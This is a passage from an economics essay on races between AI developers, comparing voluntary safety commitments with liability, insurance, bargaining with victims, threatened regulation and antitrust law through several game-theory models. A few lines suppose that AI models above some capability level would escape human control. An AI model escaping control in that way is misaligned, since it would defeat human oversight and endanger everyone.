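None of these limits depends on how much a disaster harms others, because the firms lose only their own profits. They can therefore race even when the danger to others is high. At a hazard of 0.3 they race, and each gains about 0.035 by doing so. Suppose a disaster would also harm outsiders, who discount the future at the same rate and gain nothing from faster progress. Racing would then leave firms and outsiders worse off overall if outsiders stood to lose more than about 0.77, roughly three-quarters of one firm's starting profit per period. They would very likely lose more than that in a disaster that could end an industry.

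Outsiders seem fully protected in the range where firms hold back, but only under the model's assumption that there is no danger below the threshold. If some danger remained there, self-interested firms would weigh only their own share of it, and the outsider gap would return. The model also leaves out harm that doesn't reduce the firms' profits, such as the attack on the hospital.

### What rivals cannot see

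The analysis so far has assumed that each firm immediately knows how far the other has got. But AI companies have internal models they haven't yet released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't observe it. A firm that stops cooperating can race unnoticed for the length of the delay. When the rival finds out and starts racing too, it can't catch up, because both firms are then moving at top speed.

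The formula gives the longest delay in noticing a rival's racing at which firms still hold back. At a hazard of 0.9, it is about 0.61 of a period. A firm that raced in secret for that long would build a lead of 0.3 units and, until a disaster struck, earn about 35% more than if its rival had kept level. With any longer delay, the secret race would be worth more than the 0.40 from pacing. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only about 0.09 of a period, and below 0.5 firms do not hold back whatever the delay. Above 1, they hold back however long the delay, because a firm loses by crossing the threshold even if its rival never notices.

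Firms can therefore benefit from revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators, such as staff of the research organisation METR, inside companies to shorten or remove the delay. The access Amodei has promised at Anthropic could show whether the company keeps its word, and could also reassure a rival that would otherwise speed up as a precaution. But if only one firm grants such access, it still can't see what its rival is doing.

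### How much danger comes from the race itself

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, estimates how much danger racing adds. In its model, three AI developers, or labs, each choose what share of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the remainder is used to serve customers. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge grows with time, so a lab that goes slowly is better prepared at each level of capability, but it also stays at each level longer. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

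Two forces make each lab go faster than the three would jointly choose. One is the *contest* for a commercial prize, which makes up half of the industry's value and goes to a single lab. A lab that arrives a year before both rivals has a 55% chance of winning instead of one-third, but this only moves the prize from one lab to another and adds nothing for the industry as a whole. The other is the *hazard externality*, which arises because a lab that speeds up endangers the stakes of all three labs but considers only its own.

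Gan measures these forces by how much the danger must fall for a lab to accept another month of delay. He expresses danger as cumulative hazard, the total over the takeoff period, so a 1% reduction means a fall of 0.01 in that total. Labs that decide jointly accept another month for a reduction of 0.25%, which just makes up for receiving their profits a month later. The hazard externality raises the required reduction to 0.75%, and the contest raises it to 8.3%, so a racing lab turns down many delays that would benefit the industry.

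| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest, but each lab decides alone | 0.33% | 55 months | 11.8% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule sets one research share for all three labs. It lengthens the takeoff period almost fourfold and cuts the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Ending the contest alone would cut it by 63 points. The hazard externality matters too, because the two forces multiply each other. If each lab counted all the harm its own research did to the industry but still competed for the prize, the probability would fall to 33%, which also achieves most of the reduction.

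These figures describe a scenario and do not estimate the danger from any real lab. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and sets the strength of the contest in the model to match, so the result can't prove that the contest is what drives real companies. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for 44% of the difference, averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed. If the probability at full speed is 75%, the contest's average share is 65%.

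The 69-month figure also depends on some generous assumptions. Under the common rule, the labs almost stop research but still arrive because their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. The labs' payoff includes no income from customers along the way, so the model does not account for whether they could pay for the new equipment. With the delay limited to a year, which may be more realistic, the probability of catastrophe is still 47%.

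Even the 5.8% reflects only what is best for the industry, because the common rule leaves out customers' benefits and outsiders' losses. The labs stop slowing down when another month's delay would reduce the hazard by less than 0.25%. If outsiders bore 14 of every 20 units of loss, as in the six-firm model, and lost nothing by waiting, the threshold for another month's delay would fall below 0.1%.

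Still, the rivalry gap is by far the larger of the two here. Closing it removes 69 points of risk, while any further rule could remove at most the remaining 5.8. For a catastrophe that would also ruin the firms, a binding agreement among all of them could therefore remove most of the risk, even if nobody represented outsiders in the negotiations. This conclusion does not extend to smaller harms that fall mainly on outsiders, which Gan does not model.

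Such an agreement would have to limit speed. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most they can. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but it would fall to 4.1% if a common rule also limited research. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, would not slow the race.

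Openness could slow AI development without an imposed limit. If every lab immediately published its findings about capability, no lab could get ahead, and all would advance along one shared path. Each lab's research would then bring every lab to the end of that path sooner and add to everyone's danger in the same proportion, so each would choose the pace that a common rule would set. Gan notes that real labs publish late and keep some work private, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. It would help criminals too, such as a gang that attacks a hospital. Gan's model leaves out this harm because the catastrophe it covers is a loss of control over AI.

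### Whether rivals follow a careful firm

In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows down on its own, the other two slow down as well, but by less. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop just over a quarter as large as the one the common rule achieves.

If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may speed up. With three labs, they do so if the prize is worth less than three times what each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is worth more, they slow down too. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so it offers little guidance on how real companies would react to one another's promises.

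Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. An article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, explains that if one firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. However, rivals have good reason to discount a promise that a firm may withdraw without penalty.

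In the same model, if there are enough firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the Harris School of Public Policy article that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss. Even the prospect of a shared existential catastrophe does not restrain firms in this region, though well-designed private liability could.

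This appears to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, whose firms hold back when the danger is high. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what a firm can prevent by stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the leading firm, so a leader that drops back to the threshold removes the danger for as long as it stays in front, and has a reason to do so even briefly. By contrast, a firm that expects others to cause the catastrophe anyway would lose its chance of the prize by stopping and be no safer.

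Real companies could be in either position. A company with a long lead can make everyone safer by waiting, at least until the others catch up. If several companies are almost level, they are in the prisoner's dilemma that Jones describes, and their leaders might sincerely warn of disaster while they keep building.

### Whether more firms make the race more dangerous

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms increases the danger, because a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes a catastrophe more likely depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources may improve safety, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety.

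One of the three economists, Polborn, had published a model with the opposite result a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two competitors are the worst case and that each additional one makes the others more careful. His motivating example is the wartime race for the atomic bomb, when some physicists feared that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere.

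Each player in Polborn's model decides how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology more useful in the competition that follows, but if they are looser than some critical level, which nobody knows, the technology destroys all the players. The risk depends only on the most reckless player's choice. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one reduces its own chance of winning and makes nobody safer, so all players end up equally reckless. The player that values winning most determines how reckless they are.

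In this model, if five of six firms signed an agreement and the sixth ignored it, the sixth firm alone would determine the risk. The five signatories would therefore have no selfish reason to keep their promise.

Polborn's numerical example shows the effect of the number of players. It assumes that the probability of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness, that winning is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe, and that the parameter for how strongly a more powerful technology improves the odds of winning is 3. The table shows the results beside Gan's. Only the direction of change is comparable, because the two models describe different scenarios.

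| Number of competitors | Probability of catastrophe, Polborn | Probability of catastrophe, Gan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 53% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 75% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 81% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 81% |

In Polborn's model, a player with more rivals gains less from a little extra recklessness because it is less likely to beat them all. The gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five. The main loss does not shrink in the same way, because a player who dies loses just as much however many others die. However, all the players become far more reckless if the stronger technology is almost sure to win. When the strength of technology's effect on winning is 30 instead of 3, the probability of catastrophe is about 42% with two players and 32% with five, even though the gain from winning is still only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe.

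The two models also differ in how danger adds up across labs. In Polborn's model, a second lab at the same level of recklessness adds no danger, because that level is either safe for everyone or fatal for everyone. In one version of Gan's model, each new lab adds its own hazard. Each lab can then become more cautious as the number of labs grows, but the total danger still rises in all the cases he calculates, because there are more labs where something can go wrong.

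The right assumption for AI depends on what causes the disaster. If all models above a certain capability level would escape human control, the number of labs that reach that level matters little, and the risk depends mainly on how far the boldest lab goes. If disasters come from mistakes such as a careless test or a stolen model, each additional lab adds another chance of one. Many of the harms that mainly affect outsiders come from such mistakes, so for those harms it is safer to assume that more firms mean more danger.

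Competition drives firms to take risks they would rather avoid, so they may want a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the Harris School of Public Policy article that public spirit need not be companies' only reason for calling for regulation, since rules that bind everyone also relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety. This helps to explain why executives can ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. But it also limits what we can infer from their support, because a firm that only wants protection from its rivals has reason to support rules up to the industry-best level and to resist a government that also tries to close the outsider gap.

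### Agreements that punish those who break them

The model most favourable to voluntary agreements builds on one in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize. At each step they can take safety precautions, which require time and money, or skip them and work faster. A developer that skips them risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

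Suppose careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Two developers of the same kind share the prize, but a careless pair finishes sooner, so it earns 1.5 times as much per unit of time if it avoids disaster. If the probability of disaster is below one-third, both developers do better if both are careless. If it is above 78%, even a selfish developer is careful. Between these limits, both would do better if both were careful, but careless developers win races and others imitate them. With five developers instead of two, the upper limit rises to 94%, because a single careless developer can beat all the careful ones.

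In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), the two developers can sign a safety agreement before they start. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. If a developer signs and then cuts corners, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down as punishment. A developer that refuses to sign may take any risk it likes.

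Such agreements make careful behaviour much more common in the middle range, where the developers need it. Below one-third, developers decline to sign and continue at full speed, whereas punishing everyone who skips precautions would slow them down. The regulator therefore doesn't have to know how dangerous the technology is, which is an advantage when a technology is new.

Free riding fails here because the successful developers are careful only with a partner that has signed and race against anyone else. A developer that refuses to sign therefore gains no head start over a careful rival. In the six-firm model, by contrast, the signatories kept up their effort after other firms left, and those firms benefited. So a conditional promise ("we will be careful if you are") may hold where an unconditional one would not, provided that each firm can see what the other has signed.

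Developers choose whether to sign the agreements, but must keep to them once they sign. Han and colleagues call the agreements binding and propose legal contracts to enforce them, so they are stronger than AI companies' voluntary commitments. The punishment also has to be efficient, because some developers sign and then cheat if punishing a partner slows the punisher as much as the offender. The result is good evidence for enforceable contracts between rivals, but provides little evidence about pledges without enforcement.

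No version of the 2019 model by Han and colleagues includes losses to anyone outside the race, and social welfare means the developers' average payoff. In the main version, only the careless developer loses its gains in a disaster, and Han and colleagues describe this risk as "personal". In a supplementary analysis, the careful rival also loses some or all of its payoff. This makes almost no difference in a short race, because a careful developer that faces a careless one has already lost the prize.

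This matters most for the finding that regulation can go too far. Careless developers run 1.5 races in the time of one careful race. At a 30% probability of disaster, they earn 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 in that time, slightly more than the 1 that careful developers earn, so Han and colleagues count carelessness as better for society. But outsiders face 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 disasters in the same time. If they lost more than about a ninth of the prize in each disaster, society would be better off with careful developers. At a 10% probability of disaster, the loss to outsiders would have to exceed about 2.3 times the prize. The developers would decline to sign in both cases, however large the loss to outsiders.

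## When private commitments are adequate

The firms in these models take too much risk because part of the harm falls on someone else. A voluntary commitment can still be adequate if that part is small or if the firms have a reason to take it into account. They may have one if the victims are customers who can leave, if the victims can bargain with them or sue them, or if a government threatens to legislate. Firms can also police an agreement among themselves. The six-firm model gives a scale for comparing these routes. A firm acting alone makes 1 unit of safety effort, an agreement among all six raises this to 6, and the socially best level is 20.

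### Harm to customers

A firm has a commercial reason to protect its own customers. If accounting software loses a client's records, the client demands a discount or buys from someone else.

Suppose the loss of 14 per unit of effort fell on each firm's own customers instead of outsiders, and customers could see how safe each product was. They would pay 14 more for each extra unit of effort. A firm acting alone would then value a unit at 15 and make 15 units. It would still ignore the harm to the other five firms, but an agreement among all six would account for that harm and raise effort to 20 without government action.

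In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, the economist Steven Shavell (2003) explains that a firm whose customers know the risk takes proper care even if nobody can sue it, because a dangerous product sells for less. Strangers don't buy the product, so they can't put this pressure on the firm.

Customers often know only how dangerous a type of product is on average, so a careful firm can't charge more than a careless one. If one of the six firms makes an extra unit of effort, the industry average rises by a sixth of a unit, and the firm can raise its price by only 14/6, or about 2.3. It therefore stops at 3.3 units of effort. A private remedy can work very well here. If all six firms agree to raise their effort together and customers believe them, each extra unit of effort raises the average by a full unit, and the firms recover the whole 14 in higher prices. They would again agree on 20 units.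 A trustworthy safety label would also help by letting each firm earn the full reward for its own effort.

Reputation can take the place of a label. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a monopolist whose customers can't be sure of a product's environmental quality. Quality can be inefficiently low in a single round of sales, but if sales are repeated, the firm may find it worthwhile to build a reputation for quality. However, customers learn little from experience about rare disasters. A product with a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a 95% chance of a clean record after five years, so it will usually look as safe as a product with no risk.

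Many everyday faults of AI systems meet this condition. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions can measure how often the model is wrong, and can switch suppliers. Developers compete on reliability and on protecting business data, and the bank would care about both without a regulator.

However, competition for customers works against outsiders when the harm is like that in the earlier hospital example. The gang is a customer of the company whose model it used in the attack, while the hospital is not. Honest customers may not want the safeguard either, because a filter that stops the gang will sometimes refuse a legitimate request. If each unit of safety effort lowered what customers would pay by 1, that would cancel the firm's own benefit of 1, and a firm acting alone would make no effort.

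### Bargaining with the victims

People who are not customers could pay a firm to be careful. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the two sides will agree on the outcome with the largest combined value, whichever side the law favors. One of his examples is a rancher whose cattle stray into a farmer's field. If a fence costs less than the crops it would save, one of them will pay for it. The farmer pays if the law lets the cattle roam, and the rancher pays if he would otherwise owe the farmer compensation.

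In the six-firm model, outsiders could pay the firms anything between 588 and 1,176 to raise effort from 6 to 20, and both sides would be better off. Effort would also end up at 20 if outsiders had a legal right to that level. The firms would offer at most 588 for permission to go back to 6, and outsiders would refuse because they would lose 1,176.

Suppose the figures are in millions of dollars and the outsiders are the 340 million people of the United States. Each person gains about $3.46 from the deal, and the firms need about $1.73 from each. The whole gain disappears if finding people, explaining the terms and collecting the money costs more than another $1.73 per person. A person who pays nothing is as safe as one who pays, so everyone has a reason to wait for others to pay. Larger stakes would make the negotiation more worthwhile, but people would still be tempted to free ride. Requiring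 everyone's consent would stop the free riding, but then any one person could hold out for a bigger share.

Some of the people at risk don't exist yet. If 10 of the 14 units of loss fell on future generations, living outsiders acting in their own interest would pay only to avoid the other 4, and the deal would secure only 10 units of effort. Others don't know they are at risk. A patient can't know in advance whether a gang will target her hospital or which developer's model it will use.

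Outsiders who pay a company to drop a dangerous project also give other companies a reason to announce one. And Coase's argument relies on contracts that courts enforce, but courts don't enforce voluntary commitments.

Coase thought government regulation was more likely to improve on private bargaining when many people are involved, as with smoke. His argument for bargaining works for AI when the victims are few, organised and easy to identify beforehand. If a developer found that its new model could break the software behind most bank transfers, a few large banks could ask for a month to repair the software and offer money or engineers in return. A government could bargain for everyone else and raise the payment through taxes, but it would then be deciding how much safety to buy.

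### Liability and limited assets

Courts can make a firm pay after harm has happened. If each of the six firms had to compensate outsiders in full for the harm caused by its own lack of effort, it would count the benefit of 14 to outsiders as well as its own benefit of 1, and would make 15 units of effort. Total welfare would be 1,125 out of a possible 1,200, compared with 612 under an agreement among all six firms without liability. With both full liability and an agreement, each firm would make 20 units.

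Liability is therefore the main alternative to a government target, and Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two on four points:

- **Knowledge.** Liability lets the firm decide how careful to be, which is an advantage if the firm understands its risks better than a regulator does.
- **Ability to pay.** A firm has too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds what it owns.
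- **Chance of a lawsuit.** A firm also has too little reason to prevent harm if the victims may never sue.
- **Administrative costs.** Courts have work to do only after an accident, while a regulator has to supervise firms that never cause one.

Shavell concludes that liability suits the typical accident and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for regulation.

His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), puts most of this into two formulas. Society should choose the level of care *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident and *h* is the harm. A firm facing liability minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the probability that victims sue, *y* is the firm's assets, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The firm takes the right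 amount of care only if a lawsuit is certain and its assets cover the harm.

The regulator's weakness in the model is that it doesn't know how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard to fit the average firm. That standard is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Regulation is still better than liability if lawsuits are rare enough, assets are small enough or firms are similar enough. Otherwise it is usually best to use both. The standard can then be lower than it would be without liability, because the more dangerous firms will exceed it to avoid lawsuits. If the incentive from liability is very weak, however, no firm exceeds the standard, and liability adds nothing.

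If each of the six firms could pay for only half the harm it did to outsiders, it would count that harm as 7 instead of 14 and make 8 units of effort instead of 15. Total welfare would then be 768, which is more than the firms' own agreement achieves even when every firm keeps it, so liability can do more good than such an agreement even if it is only half effective. If victims also won only half of their cases, each firm would expect to pay for a quarter of the harm and would make 4.5 units of effort.

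Liability may not deter AI developers enough, since the harm they cause may be hard to trace to them and larger than their assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that limited assets distort a company's decisions about whether to take on a risky activity and how much to spend on safety. For example, an electricity company with $100 million can lose no more than that in a nuclear accident that costs others billions. It may therefore build a nuclear plant that it shouldn't build, and then spend too little on running it safely.

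The form of liability also affects how much care such a company takes. Suppose an AI developer has assets of $40 billion and its model has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $3.5 billion would cut that chance to 2%, preventing an expected loss of $8 billion, so it is worth taking. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays whenever it causes harm. The precaution then saves the developer only 8% of $40 billion, or $3.2 billion, so the developer skips it. Under a *negligence* rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. Skipping the precaution then means an expected payment of $4 billion, while taking it removes the liability, so the developer takes it.

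Negligence rules can work even when a firm could not pay for all the harm. But a court has to decide what proper care would have been, which is hard when developers' own safety frameworks differ. A careful firm also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to consider whether to release the system at all.

### Insurance and shared liability

Insurance could supply the money a firm lacks, but a firm has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses he would not otherwise bear. A firm that cares only about its average profit, not how much profit varies, would buy no cover.

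A government can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for car owners. If insurers can see how careful a firm is, they charge careless firms more, and the firm takes proper care. If they can't, the premium is the same whatever the firm does. In Shavell's model, a fully insured firm then takes no care, whereas an uninsured firm still risks its own assets. Alternatively, a government can allow only firms with enough assets to pay for an accident to operate. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this may wrongly keep out firms with few assets. In AI, such a rule would favour the largest developers.

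An insurer could check some of a developer's precautions, such as testing its filters or restricting access to a dangerous model. The quality of research on controlling future systems is much harder to check, and insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to base premiums on. Evaluators who work inside companies could make precautions easier to observe.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes a way to raise more money without relying on commercial insurers. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. Each firm's share would depend on how risky it was, which could be estimated from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The proposal is based on American guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the claims of a competitor that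 fails.

Suppose each firm in the six-firm model can pay for half the harm it does to outsiders, and the other five split the remaining 7 equally. A firm acting alone still makes only 8 units, because its rivals pay for the other half. But the six firms together bear the whole loss, so their best agreement is 20 units each. It would be 13 if the unpaid half fell on outsiders. Shared liability therefore turns the outsider gap into a rivalry gap, which an agreement can close. The firms must still reach and keep that agreement, and by the same reasoning as before, no more than three would sign if the others went ahead without any firm that refused. Those three would make 12.8 units each and the rest 8.

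Friedman expects firms to watch one another more closely and to share safety technology, since each would pay for the others' failures. They might also form mutual insurance funds, as large American law firms do, with more cover for members that meet higher safety standards. However, if a firm could lower its share of the cost of failures only by owning less computing power, it would have a reason to stay small but no extra reason to be careful.

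Sharing the cost could also make firms more reckless. Friedman's main safeguard is that others pay only after the responsible firm has used up its own assets. He notes that a developer's collapse might then put its staff and technology in the hands of a less careful owner. His alternatives include a fixed threshold and payments that the responsible firm must later repay.

The proposal requires a new law, so it is not purely private, but it would let firms choose how to become safe. It works only if courts hold developers liable, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. The industry could also pay damages only up to its combined assets, and the harm from a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic might exceed them.

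### The threat of regulation

A government can also strengthen a voluntary agreement by threatening to legislate if the firms refuse it. The standard model comes from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). An earlier version, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), explains that an agreement may cost a polluter less than legislation because it allows more flexibility. Both sides may then prefer an agreement.

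Without any threat of a law, each of the six firms would accept an effort of up to 11 rather than have no agreement. If refusing brought a 50% chance of a law that requires 20, each firm would get −80 under the law and 5.5 without it, an average of about −37. An agreement at effort *s* gives each firm 6*s* − *s*²/2, which stays above −37 until *s* reaches about 16.5, so that becomes the most the firms would accept. A 10% chance of the law would raise the limit from 11 to only about 12.5, while a certain law would raise it to 20.

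The firms would accept 16.5, but they would much rather agree on less. If they write the terms and the government can only accept or refuse, a government that wants the highest total welfare compares their offer with an even chance of 1,200 or 117. That chance gives an average welfare of 658.5, which an agreement at about 6.6 also achieves. The same threat can therefore produce anything from 6.6 to 16.5, depending on which side has more bargaining power. Segerson and Miceli likewise find that the result depends on both bargaining power and the strength of the threat.

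Firms may also act before anyone proposes a law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett model companies that cut pollution just enough that campaigning for regulation isn't worth the cost. Suppose a campaign costs outsiders 420 and is sure to win a law requiring 20 units from each firm. Outsiders gain 1,680 from the law, or 1,260 after paying for the campaign. They gain the same 1,260 if the firms voluntarily make 15 units each, so the firms can avoid the law by doing that. If the campaign costs 1,176, the firms need to make only 6 units each. People who are too scattered to bargain with firms will usually also find it expensive to campaign against them, so the threat of a law is weakest for the outsiders who most need it.

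A threat can also reduce free riding. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) study an industry that will face an emissions tax if it misses a collective target. They find that some firms have a reason to join an agreement even though others free ride. In the six-firm model, the outcome depends on how the government responds to a refusal. With an agreement at 16, each signatory gets −32. If a single refusal brings the even chance of a law, the firm that refuses expects −37, so it signs. If the government would tolerate one absentee, that firm could make 1 unit while the others made 16, and end with 80.5.

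The agreement is formally voluntary, but it lasts only as long as the government's threat of a law. At an effort of 16, every firm would be better off with no agreement, so firms will start to leave once they stop expecting a law. The existence of an agreement does not prove that there was a threat. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that agreements in which a government offers firms publicity and modest technical help may be weak tools, used when political opposition rules out a tax. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, argues that a voluntary agreement can even raise firms' costs and lower social welfare.

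The threat of AI regulation in the United States has changed quickly. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), the technology industry had bet heavily on the Trump administration's hands-off approach. By June 2026 the administration was proposing a system for vetting AI models, and some in the industry were longing for Biden-era regulation. Companies therefore can't dismiss the prospect of binding rules. But a threat that comes and goes with politics gives them more reason to make a quick concession than to pay for years of safety research.

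### Agreements that firms enforce themselves

Firms can also enforce an agreement on their own if all of them have signed it, each can see what the others do, and they punish anyone who cheats. In the six-firm model, a firm that secretly drops from 6 units to 1 gains 12.5 a year until the others notice. If they then abandon the agreement for good, it loses 12.5 a year compared with complying. A firm that values next year's payoff at 80% of this year's will comply if the others would discover cheating within about three years.

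This calculation assumes that firms believe the threat, which they may not. The time limit does not depend on the number of firms, but fewer firms can more easily monitor one another and agree on terms. America's nuclear operators, who inspect one another and are overseen by a federal regulator, come close to meeting the condition.

There are few leading AI developers, and some already cooperate. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. But rivals may not learn for months what a company's internal systems can do, and a developer that is new or based in another country may not join the agreement. In Polborn's model, a single developer outside the agreement is enough to defeat its purpose.

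### Antitrust limits

American companies that want to make a strong agreement face a further obstacle in the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

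Sharing information about accidents or testing each other's models is easier to defend under antitrust law than slowing down together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) says a coordinated pause, in which all developers stop when a model shows a dangerous ability, could be the most useful safety measure available. But a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, which the Sherman Act was meant to stop. Felstead adds that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies even if they would win.

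On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports and do not claim the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They want an injunction and three times their losses. According to Scripps News's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on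 AI slowdown* (2026), the people the alleged agreement might have harmed are paying subscribers.

Safety may be a weak defence for such an agreement. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. One of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Most experts in the survey opposed a special exemption for AI but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested that the Department of Justice review particular proposals in advance.

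Congress could also change the law. One statute already protects joint research by limiting damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary restrictions tied to a specific danger. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Others think companies can do a good deal under existing law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller describes several routes to joint safety work that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

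Critics suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are consistent if a company mainly wants protection from its rivals' recklessness, since either a rule or an agreement could provide it. But the suspicion is reasonable, because firms allowed to agree to delay a dangerous model could also delay a harmless improvement, which would hurt their customers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar objection from the administration, that the exemption would protect established companies from competition.

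Even a well-drafted exemption would only remove a legal obstacle to the firms' own agreement at 6. That agreement closes the rivalry gap but leaves the outsider gap, which is small for a scandal that mainly damages the industry but large for harm such as the attack on the hospital.

### Which condition applies?

Whether private commitments are adequate depends on the harm, because the same AI model can give a bank wrong answers, help a gang attack a hospital and contribute to a catastrophe. The table shows each firm's safety effort in the six-firm model, where a firm acting alone makes 1 unit of effort and the best level for society is 20.

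| Question about the harm | Effort if the answer is yes | What to check for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does it fall on customers who can compare the safety of products? | 15, or 20 with an agreement among all firms | Customers may see everyday errors but not rare disasters |
| Can the victims organise and pay for an enforceable deal? | 20 | A few banks might; millions of strangers, and people not yet born, cannot |
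| Can victims prove who caused it and collect full damages? | 15, but 8 if firms can pay only half | Harm may be hard to trace or exceed a developer's assets |
| Will a law follow if firms refuse to act? | 6.6 to 16.5 with an even chance of a law requiring 20 | The threat must last as long as the danger |
| Have all firms signed, and can they detect and punish cheating? | 6 | Enough only if the firms themselves bear most of the harm |

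## What laboratory experiments show about harm to third parties

Most of the models so far assume that a firm gives no weight to outsiders' losses. Economists have tested a similar assumption about people. In a typical experiment, participants earn real money by trading or cooperating, and their choices also raise or lower the earnings of someone who has no say. Many participants give some weight to that person's losses, but most give them much less weight than their own.

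### A market that harms its own traders

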